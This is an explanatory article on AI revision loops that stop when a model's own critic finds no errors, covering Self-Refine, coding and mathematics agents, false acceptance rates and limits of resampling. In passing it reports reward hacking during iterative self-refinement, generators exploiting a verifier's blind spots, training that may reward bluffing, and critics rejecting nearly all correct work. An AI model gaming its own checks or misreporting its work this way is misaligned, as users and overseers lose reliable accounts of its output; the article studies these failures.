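# Revision loops that stop when the model finds no errors in its own work

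## What is a revision loop that stops on the model's own verdict?

A revision loop is a procedure for drafting a piece of work, then repeatedly criticising and revising it until a stopping rule is met. People have long worked this way, with an editor or referee supplying the criticism. In many AI systems, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) does the drafting, criticism and revision. The loop ends when the model is asked to look for errors in its latest draft and reports none.

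The critic is the model call that checks the draft for errors, and a clean verdict is a report that it found none, or none that need fixing. The critic is usually the same model that wrote the draft, given different instructions. The loop is appealing mainly because it needs no human reader or answer key. Without them, the quality of the finished work depends heavily on how reliable a clean verdict is.

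### The Self-Refine algorithm

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) presents the simplest form of the loop. One model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, using a separate prompt for each step and no extra training. In the steps below, *x* is the task and *t* is the round, counting from zero.

1. **Draft.** The model receives *x* and writes a first draft, *y*₀.
2. **Feedback.** The same model receives *x* and the current draft *y*ₜ, and writes feedback, *fb*ₜ. Examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that points at a particular phrase and proposes a particular change.
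3. **Stop test.** A function, stop(*fb*ₜ, *t*), takes the feedback and the round number. If it returns yes, the loop ends and *y*ₜ is the output.
4. **Revision.** Otherwise the model receives the task, all the drafts so far and all the feedback so far, and writes *y*ₜ₊₁. The loop goes back to step 2.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The first draft is a program that adds them one at a time. The feedback calls this slow and suggests the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, and the revised program uses the formula.

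The stop test uses only the round number and the feedback the model has just written about its own draft. Madaan and colleagues capped the rounds at four in their main experiments. From the feedback, the program extracts what they call a "stopping indicator", such as a score. Neither input carries any information about whether the draft is right beyond what the model detected. A loop that stops because of the feedback returns a draft that has just passed the model's review, but one that stops at the cap may return a draft in which the model has just found faults.

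### Stopping rules and where they run

The simplest rule stops the loop after one clean verdict. A second rule has the critic grade each draft and stops once the grade reaches a threshold. Stricter designs require several clean verdicts in a row (one pipeline for olympiad proofs requires five). The last common rule runs a fixed number of rounds whatever the critic finds. Madaan and colleagues, for example, used five rounds to make code more readable. Most working systems combine a verdict with a cap on the number of rounds, so the loop ends even if the critic never approves a draft.

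Google's *Loop template workflow agent*, a documentation page for its agent-building kit, gives sample code for a document pipeline that follows the clean-verdict rule almost exactly. The writer, critic and reviser all call the same Gemini model. The loop ends when the critic's reply is exactly "No major issues found." or after five rounds. Revision comes last in each round, so if the loop ends at the cap, the critic never reviews the final revision. One version of the critic's instructions adds that the document "doesn't need to be perfect". Version 2.0 of the kit replaced this template with more flexible workflows in two of the programming languages it supports.

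Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, use the same pattern. In *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025) describe a critic inside Google's agent Jules that flags problems in a proposed change and hands it back "until no further issues remain". They still tell users to review the code carefully. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that another critic, which reviews plans that go ahead without human approval, cut task failures by 9.5%. That is decent evidence that criticism helps, but it doesn't show how many bad plans the critic passed.

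Other coding agents combine the model's judgment with evidence from elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide to its agent Codex, the agent can work for many hours and stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition". Anthropic's *Loop engineering* states that its agent, Claude Code, ordinarily stops when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. Claude Code also has a command, /goal, that lets a separate, smaller model decide when to stop. According to Anthropic's documentation, this second model reads the conversation but doesn't run commands or open files, so it can confirm that a test result appears in the record but can't find a bug that no test covered. Both companies advise users to choose conditions that a test or measurement can settle. When users do so, the decision to stop depends only partly on the model's own verdict.

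Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists this kind of loop, which it calls "evaluator-optimizer", among the three designs the company sees most often in production. An earlier Anthropic recipe, *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), recommends the loop when the evaluation criteria are clear and the model "can provide meaningful feedback". The second condition is harder to establish in advance.

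In mathematics, these loops write proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on formal proof checking, notes that mathematical agents increasingly work by repeated generation, critique and revision. A prominent example is Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. It has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, each of which calls a base model, and they run until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, likens a similar system, Rethlas, to one mathematician and a referee. The proofs in these loops are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so approval means that a language model read the argument and found no fault. A formal proof checker, by contrast, is a conventional program that tests every step against fixed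 rules. *ReasFlow* (2026), which presents a system for applied mathematics with a loop of this kind, states that a finished report may still contain errors and that human evaluation remains necessary.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A draft is either right or wrong, and the critic either passes it or reports an error. That makes four cases.

| | Clean verdict | Adverse verdict |
|---|---|---|
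| **Draft is right** | Correct acceptance: the loop ends and good work goes out | False rejection: a good draft goes back for revision |
| **Draft is wrong** | False acceptance: the loop ends and the error goes out | Correct rejection: the loop goes on, with a chance of repair |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong drafts that receive a clean verdict. The false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts in which the critic reports an error. The two rates have different denominators, and a single accuracy figure for the critic can hide a very high error rate in one of them. For example, if 90% of the writer's drafts are correct, a critic that passes every draft gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, with a false rejection rate of zero and a false acceptance rate of 100%.

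The two mistakes also have different consequences under a clean-verdict rule. A false rejection wastes a round and risks a needless change to a good draft, but another verdict follows. A false acceptance ends the loop, so no later round can catch the missed error.

### Why people expected it to work

People hope this kind of loop will work because recognising a mistake often seems easier than avoiding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a filled grid is trivial. If language models are also better at checking than at writing, a model can catch errors from its first pass in its second.

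In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) sort the supposed advantage of judging an answer over producing one into three kinds. With facts, it is the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. With computation, it comes from the distinction between P and NP, roughly between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. With taste, it is the difference between seeing that Shakespeare is good and being able to write like him. There is no particular reason to expect a model with one of these advantages to have the others.

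The evidence for the factual kind is fairly strong. Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained four families of open models on sentences stating them. In every family, the models could distinguish true statements of a fact from false ones before they could produce the fact. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google showed the same order on real data such as share prices and basketball scores. For computation, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that models trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (round trips through a network that visit each point exactly once) learned to verify them accurately but still could not generate them.

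Neither result quite describes a revision loop, because the false statements in the first came from the experimenters, and the models in the second were trained specifically to give verdicts. A critic in a revision loop often has no such training for its task, and the wrong drafts it sees were plausible enough for the same model to write. Davidson and colleagues point out that the difficulty of checking depends heavily on the wrong answer, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". They also found that after further training had replaced an old fact with a new one, models gave only the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both answers as correct when asked to check them.

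Aletheia is a closer and more encouraging example. Feng and colleagues found that a model could recognise flaws it had first overlooked once they separated its final answer from the long reasoning that produced it. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that the reasoning may act as misleading support, making a wrong solution seem more likely to be correct than it is. Aletheia scored 95.1% on a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, higher than a system that used the same base model without the separate verifier. It also returned no solution for more than 40% of a set of PhD-level exercises, so its verifier clearly did not approve everything.

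### What Self-Refine found in 2023

Madaan and colleagues tried their loop on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but the improvement varied widely between tasks. These are the percentage scores on five of the tasks for the model alone and for the same model inside the loop.

| Task | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT in the loop | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 in the loop |
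|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Sentences using 20–30 given concepts | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The figures in the first two rows are preference rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred one version. In the dialogue row each pair adds up to 100, so the 49-point "gain" for GPT-4 is the difference between the preference rates for the loop's version and the first draft. GPT-4 was the judge for both rows. Human judges also favored the loop's version of GPT-4's dialogue responses, preferring it in 54% of cases and the first draft in 16%, and rated the rest equal. The gain on the third task makes intuitive sense because a concept missing from a sentence is easy to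 spot on a second reading.

The loop barely changed scores in mathematics. GPT-3.5, the third model in the study, scored 64.1% with and without it, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gained 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to tell whether there was any error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

We can estimate the false acceptance rate from that number if it refers to ChatGPT's first drafts on the same test. Of every 100 answers, about 75 were right and 25 wrong, and only 6 drew any criticism. Even if all 6 criticisms were of wrong answers, the other 19 wrong answers passed, a false acceptance rate of at least three in four. ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than the models in use now, so we can infer little about them from this rate (later studies have measured newer models directly). But it does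 explain why the loop stopped at once, with no criticism to act on, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Madaan and colleagues then changed only the stop decision. An answer key determined whether an answer was revised, while the same model still wrote the feedback and revisions. GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 less than one. The paper's text describes these gains as "5%+", which is more than its table shows. An appendix also shows mathematics scores rising from 71.3% to 76.2% over four rounds, but that loop also used the correct answers, so the rise is not evidence of a model correcting itself.

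An outside signal worked better than the model's own verdict for all three models, but the gains were small compared with the number of errors. ChatGPT got about 25 of every 100 answers wrong, and the answer key helped it fix one or two of them. A signal that an answer is wrong doesn't show where the error is. When Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed cases from the mathematics and code-speed tasks, they found that the feedback misplaced the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

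## Does stopping on a clean verdict select for errors the critic cannot see?

In one sense, stopping on a clean verdict always selects for errors the critic cannot see, as simple arithmetic shows. The amount of harm depends on how good the initial drafts were and on what the system does with the ones the critic rejects.

### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose a share *p* of the writer's drafts are correct. Let *r* be the critic's false rejection rate and *f* its false acceptance rate. Out of all drafts, then, *p*(1 − *r*) are correct and pass, and (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the correct drafts that pass by all the drafts that pass:

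P(correct | clean verdict) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Statisticians call this quantity the critic's precision. It is higher than *p* whenever the critic passes correct drafts more often than wrong ones, so even a mediocre critic's approval is some evidence that a draft is correct. But precision also depends on the writer. A clean verdict multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by (1 − *r*)/*f*. For a critic that passes 95% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, that factor is a little over three. It would raise odds of 3 to 2 to about 5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 would rise only to about 1 to 6, and the draft would still probably be wrong.

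### Visible and hidden errors

Using a single false acceptance rate assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. We can instead assume two kinds of error. The critic usually reports visible errors when asked, but it almost always misses hidden errors, even when asked repeatedly.

In a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, each for a different task, 60 are correct, and the critic passes 95% of those. Thirty have visible errors, and it passes 10% of them. Ten have hidden errors, and it passes 90% of them.

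| | First drafts | Drafts that pass the first check | Delivered after redrawing every reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 57 | 83 |
| Visible error | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| Hidden error | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 100 |

If the system discards the rejected drafts, 69 remain, and 12 of those are wrong. Hidden errors made up a quarter of all errors before the check (10 of 40) and three quarters afterwards (9 of 12).

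Most systems have to deliver something for every task, though. The simplest way is to throw away each rejected draft and write a new one from scratch until one passes, which researchers call resampling or rejection sampling. If the new drafts have the same mix as the old ones, the final 100 will have the same proportions as the first 69 that passed. Total errors fall from 40% to about 17% of the work, but hidden errors rise from 10% to 13%.

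Redrawing multiplies the share of hidden errors by the critic's pass rate for hidden errors divided by its pass rate for the average draft, here 0.90/0.69. Hidden errors therefore rise whenever the critic accepts them more often than it accepts the average draft. This can happen even with a good critic. If the critic caught every visible error, total errors would fall further, to 13.6%, but all of them would be hidden, and there would be slightly more hidden errors than before.

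On a hard task, the same critic might review drafts of which 5% are correct, 75% have visible errors and 20% have hidden ones. About 30 of every 100 drafts pass, and fewer than 5 of those are correct. If the system generates new drafts until every piece of work passes, about 16% of what it delivers is correct and nearly 60% has a hidden error. The user sees a clean verdict on every piece of work in both cases, but the work is much less likely to be correct on the hard task (16% against 83%), even though the critic's false acceptance rate is slightly lower (27% against 30%).

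Language-model judges tend to miss the same errors, though errors don't divide neatly into those that judges catch and those they miss. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed published verdicts from eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, a judge passed 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have got past at least six of the eight. In fact, a third did. The judges were different models, so this doesn't directly measure what one model misses in its own work, but it suggests that some wrong answers are hidden from most judges of this kind.

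### Three things "selects for" can mean

The weakest claim is that **a larger share of the remaining errors is hidden**. Under discarding or redrawing, this requires only that the critic passes hidden errors more often than visible ones, which is true by definition. In the example, the critic passes hidden errors nine times as often, so the ratio of hidden to visible errors goes from 1:3 to 3:1. Any filter has this effect. In software testing, Beizer (1990) called it the pesticide paradox in *Software Testing Techniques*, because every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs". *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) similarly separates errors a verifier detects, which a corrective loop can act on, from errors it misses, which get no direct correction. A few subtle errors are usually better than many errors of all kinds, so this isn't a reason to avoid checking. But a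 later reader who looks for the same things as the critic will think the work is cleaner than it is.

A stronger claim, that **more of the delivered work has hidden errors**, can be false. In the example, the critic sends back 31 drafts, only one of which has a hidden error. Hidden errors become more common across the 100 tasks only if more than one of the 31 replacements has one, a rate of about 3%. Redrawing gives a rate of 13%, so it does make them more common. If the system discards the rejects instead, the number of hidden errors falls from ten to nine, although they make up a larger share of the 69 drafts that remain. If a reviser repaired all 31 drafts without doing any damage, the system would deliver 88 correct drafts, 3 with visible errors and 9 with hidden ones. So for a loop that revises, the claim depends on how often revision repairs a draft and how often it damages one, and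 those rates can't be derived from Bayes' rule.

The strongest claim is that revision creates errors the critic can't see. Sampling new drafts until one passes can't do this, because it only collects more of the mistakes the writer already makes. The reviser would have to turn a correct draft, or one with an error the critic can see, into a draft with an error the critic misses. That could happen if, say, it deleted the step the critic objected to but kept the conclusion.

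To show that this happens, a grader independent of the critic has to assess the same work after each round. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model wrote essays, then repeatedly scored and revised them, while people rated them by the same criteria. The paper counted a significant gap between the model's scores and the human ratings as "reward hacking", meaning that the score improved without a matching improvement in the work.

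There is at least a good theoretical reason to worry. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) notes that a generator that adapts to the verifier's past output can search for drafts that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier that is reliable on isolated drafts can then accumulate false acceptances as the loop reuses it. In that case *f* changes from round to round, and the calculations above are too optimistic. For systems that return the first draft that passes, Hegazy and colleagues aim to control the probability that this first acceptance is false. Their method uses past runs with known answers to decide how strong the evidence for a draft must be to keep this probability below a level the user chooses.

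### The limit on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the verifier sometimes passes wrong answers, redrawing until an answer passes has an accuracy ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

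Iyengar gives the exact formula for a single task. Let *a* be the probability that a draft is correct and passes, and *s* the probability that it passes at all. After up to *N* attempts, the probability of delivering a correct answer is

(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

As *N* grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the success rate approaches *a*/*s*, the verifier's precision. With the numbers from the easier example, the success rate is 57% with one attempt, 75% with two and 80% with three. The limit is just under 83%, so almost all the benefit comes from the first few attempts.

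Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The verifier was each set's original unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A hidden error was a bug that these tests didn't cover. The team used a much larger set of tests, which the verifier didn't include, as the answer key. For most models, they used 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

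Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong than those from stronger models. Many of the weaker models were less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one. The tasks with the poorest tests accounted for most of the effect. This is consistent with the problem being errors the verifier misses, but it also means that the limit on accuracy could be much higher with better tests.

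Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. Later attempts are riskier, even though each is a fresh draw from the same model, because easy tasks pass early and a task still running after several rejections is probably hard.

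The rates they report for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, make this concrete. On the 58% of tasks that were easy, 87% of its programs were correct. On the other 42%, only 13% were. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through these rates gives the following:

| Attempt on which a program first passes | Probability that the program is wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
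| Second | 42% |
| Third | 58% |
| Limit after many rejections | 63% |

If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a program is worth accepting only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%. Here, that means making one attempt and giving up if it fails. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

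These figures also show a problem with the example of 100 drafts, which gave every task the same mix. With Llama 3.1 8B, redrawing until every task has a passing program would leave 28% of the delivered programs wrong, because the loop eventually delivers a program for each hard task too. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's average rates gives an estimate of only 16%. Where difficulty varies a lot, a precision figure averaged over tasks will make a redrawing loop look better than it is.

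Human graders have found the same pattern in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts re-mark answers that an automatic verifier had passed. On problems where an answer passed within two attempts, 28% of the passing answers were wrong. The figure was 35% where it took three or four attempts and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models that graded the same work put the last figure at only 24% and 13%. So the number of rejections before a clean verdict is useful evidence, and a system that reports only the verdict throws it away. (The inference is weaker for a loop that revises, since a later draft may really be better than an earlier one.)

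### Later work on the limit

Stroebl and colleagues first released the paper in November 2024 as *Inference Scaling FLaws*. They argued that there is "no free lunch" because resampling can improve accuracy indefinitely only if the verifier is perfect. They published the paper under its present title at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Later researchers mostly accept that an imperfect verifier limits the accuracy resampling can reach, but disagree about where the limit lies.

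Iyengar found that across 17 models on HumanEval, wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues compared the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both results can hold because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, then 17% of its passing programs are wrong. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, then 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The stronger model's work is much more trustworthy overall, but a fixed set of tests is much less likely to catch the mistakes it does make.

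This isn't inevitable with every kind of verifier. Iyengar also examined 19 reward models, which score answers instead of passing or failing them. With a fixed passing score, the stronger of two writers got more of its wrong answers past 16 of the 19 models. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score for each writer so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

It is also hard to tell from a short trial where the ceiling lies. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that results with little computing generally can't predict results with a lot. The answer is to measure the verifier's mistakes as well as the loop's early progress. Iyengar did this with small labelled samples. On programming contest problems with real tests, the method forecast success at up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of about two percentage points, but it did worse than simple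 curve fitting when the system submitted the highest-scoring candidate.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They sampled many answers, had the model verify them itself and selected the best. Performance kept improving as they scaled this up, and it lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning performance above that of o1-Preview, OpenAI's reasoning model. These gains do not rule out a ceiling, since a ceiling can be far above the starting point, and the method chose the best of many candidates rather than stopping at the first that passed. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a less encouraging result with two small models. Search guided by a verifier beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but eventually fell behind as the number of samples grew, because the verifiers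 misranked candidates.

### When the loop is still worth running

A redrawing loop improves accuracy whenever the critic's precision is higher than the writer's accuracy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference "verifier gain". When they resampled answers up to ten times with 144 pairings of writer and critic, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, and it was close to zero for the strongest reasoning models.

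Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work as they write, which leaves little for a separate check to add. That seems plausible to me, and it fits the example, because if the writer has already removed most of its visible errors, most of the errors that reach the critic are hidden.

When redrawing produces a gain, its value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the easier example, redrawing removes about 26 visible errors per 100 tasks and adds 3 hidden ones. That is worthwhile unless a hidden error does more than eight times as much harm as a visible one. It might, if a person reads the work afterwards and would have caught most of the visible errors anyway.

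For a critic that ends the loop, false acceptances usually matter more than false rejections. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a system for olympiad proofs, says that the balance between the two kinds of mistake matters more than accuracy for its verifier. On the hard task, eliminating false rejections would raise the share of correct work only from 15.7% to 16.4%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 27%.

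However, a strict verifier can reduce the number of problems solved if there are no further attempts. Iyengar studied a coding agent that solved 32.5% of a set of real software problems in one attempt. Filtering those attempts with a language-model verifier cut the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and nothing replaced them.

Even on the hard task, the loop may be worth running for someone who plans to check the results. They would have to read about six passing drafts to find a correct one, instead of twenty unfiltered ones. Someone who uses the first draft that passes will get a wrong one about five times in six.

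## How often does the model pass its own wrong work?

Measured false acceptance rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model and the task. A low rate doesn't always mean the critic is good at telling right from wrong, because some critics with low rates rejected nearly everything, including correct work.

### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again using the review. They used grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). In one version, the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model went through two rounds and decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives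 the percentage of correct answers.

| | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key could only help, since it stopped the loop from changing correct answers. Without the key, every score fell. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

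The models lost accuracy by changing correct answers to wrong ones. On 200 of the mathematics questions, GPT-4 got 191 right at first but only 178 after two rounds, so at least 13 correct answers became wrong. In Self-Refine, by contrast, ChatGPT approved 94% of its answers to the same kind of problem. The two loops used different prompts, and the wording of the review request affects the results. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, lost 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K under three different wordings, or at most three questions in 200. Llama-2, a weaker open model, lost at least 20 points under all three.

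Huang and colleagues also tested whether the extra computing would help more if the model wasn't asked to criticise answers. They compared a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common. A single answer scored 76.7% on GSM8K. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency scored 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem in Self-Refine's sentence-writing task, where the loop had raised ChatGPT's score to 67%. The feedback prompt contained useful instructions that the first prompt lacked. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and the loop then lowered the score to 75.1%.

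None of this gives a false acceptance rate, because the model always answered again, even after a favourable review. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran a loop that really did stop on GPT-4's own approval, or after 15 rounds. They avoided multiple-choice questions, where a model that learns its answer is wrong can simply try another option. Their tasks were:

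- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required arrangement.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same planning problems with the names disguised.

For comparison, they replaced GPT-4's verdict with a sound verifier, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer to the question it was given. Conventional programs can check answers this way for all four tasks. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of 100 problems solved. The last two show GPT-4's verdicts on a larger set of proposed solutions.

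| | One attempt | GPT-4 decides when to stop | Sound verifier decides | Wrong solutions GPT-4 passed | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the loop failed mainly because GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution. The loop then ran out of rounds and returned a later, usually worse answer. In graph colouring, GPT-4 passed 4.2% of correct solutions and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right. Its critiques often cited edges that did not exist in the graph.

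On a hard task, even a fairly accurate critic can pass more wrong answers than correct ones. In Game of 24, GPT-4's verdicts were 87% accurate, but only 5 of its 100 first attempts were correct, so at the measured rates it would pass about four correct answers and ten wrong ones. The loop succeeded only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 started at 40%, recognised most correct plans and gained 15 points.

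The sound verifier's advantage came mostly from determining when to stop. When Stechly and colleagues removed all feedback and asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times until the verifier accepted an answer, GPT-4 solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the problems, in the order of the table. These results are close to those with feedback, except in Game of 24, where GPT-4 needed 25 attempts to match them.

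### Does training a model to criticise fix this?

GPT-4 had no special training as a critic of plans or colourings. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained a small mathematics model on 50,000 critiques GPT-4o had written of other answers. The training clearly helped in one respect, raising the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 57.1% when it simply answered questions.

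Wang and colleagues then put the trained model in a loop. It wrote a solution, judged it in a separate call and started again if the verdict was "Incorrect", for up to eight attempts. The loop needs some variation to avoid repeating the same answer, and a setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At the lowest temperature they tried in the loop, it scored 77.9% on the MATH benchmark, against 78.8% for a single answer at that temperature and 80.2% for a single answer with no variation. They describe the loop as consistently worse than answering directly, which is nearly right, but at the highest temperature the loop scored half a point higher on one of the two benchmarks.

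In one of their examples, the model makes both kinds of mistake on the same question. Chandra has four bowls and four glasses in matching colours, and the question is how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible. The problem mentions a blue bowl with a yellow glass, so the colours need not match. The model once answered that there was one pairing, since each bowl must go with its matching glass, and then approved that answer. Another time it gave the right answer, 16, but rejected it for assuming that the colours had to match, which the solution had not assumed.

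Wang and colleagues read 50 of the GPT-4o critiques used for training and found inaccuracies in about 20%, so training on better critiques might produce a better critic.

### Ten agents that check their work by running it

Coding agents have an advantage over these models because they can run a program and see what happens. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that work by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times.

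It is hard to tell after the fact whether an agent's check was right, because the agent keeps changing the work that it checked. Luo and colleagues got around this by reconstructing the work as it stood at the moment of the check:

1. Three language models read the record of each run and located the earliest command after which a complete solution existed. Luo and colleagues call this solution the candidate.
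2. The same models classified the agent's first checks of the candidate: they exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result.
3. A program repeated the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the computer environment, up to the point where the candidate existed.
4. The benchmark's official tests then determined whether that candidate was correct.

The replay worked in 98% of cases. The agents checked their candidates more than 99% of the time without being told to. On average, their checks detected 61.43% of the wrong candidates and passed the rest. Only 51.52% of the candidates that passed were correct.

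That second figure depends heavily on how good the candidates were to begin with. The table shows four of the models and the average of all ten.

| | First candidates correct | Wrong candidates detected | Passed candidates that were correct | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 79% |
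| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 78% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 57% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did. But the candidates it passed were less than half as likely to be correct as those GPT-5.5 passed, because 88% of its candidates were wrong before any check. If only 12% of GPT-5.5's candidates had been correct before checking, then by Bayes' rule only about 20% of those it passed would have been correct. As in Iyengar's study of HumanEval, the stronger models were more likely to pass their own mistakes, but the candidates they passed were still more likely to be correct because they wrote better candidates to begin with.

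The study also found that when a check reported an error, the candidate was wrong 92.65% of the time. That figure is high partly because so many candidates were wrong. If 90% of them had been correct, fewer than half of the error reports would have been right at the same detection rates. The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first candidate and the final solution. All ten models gained at least 14 points. These gains are much larger than those from the early loops, and the obvious reason is that a compiler or a failed command supplied evidence that the model could not have produced by rereading its work. Some of the gain also comes from ordinary debugging, since the agent may never have run its first complete candidate.

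The 51.52% describes only the first round of checks, and an agent could go on to test something else, so it doesn't exactly measure how reliable a decision to stop is. One narrow check with the expected result also counted as a pass, even if it covered a small part of the task. The classifications came from three language models, which agreed fully with human-reviewed labels on only 77% to 87% of a calibration set of 20 runs. Taking a majority vote among the three should reduce those errors, but some will remain.

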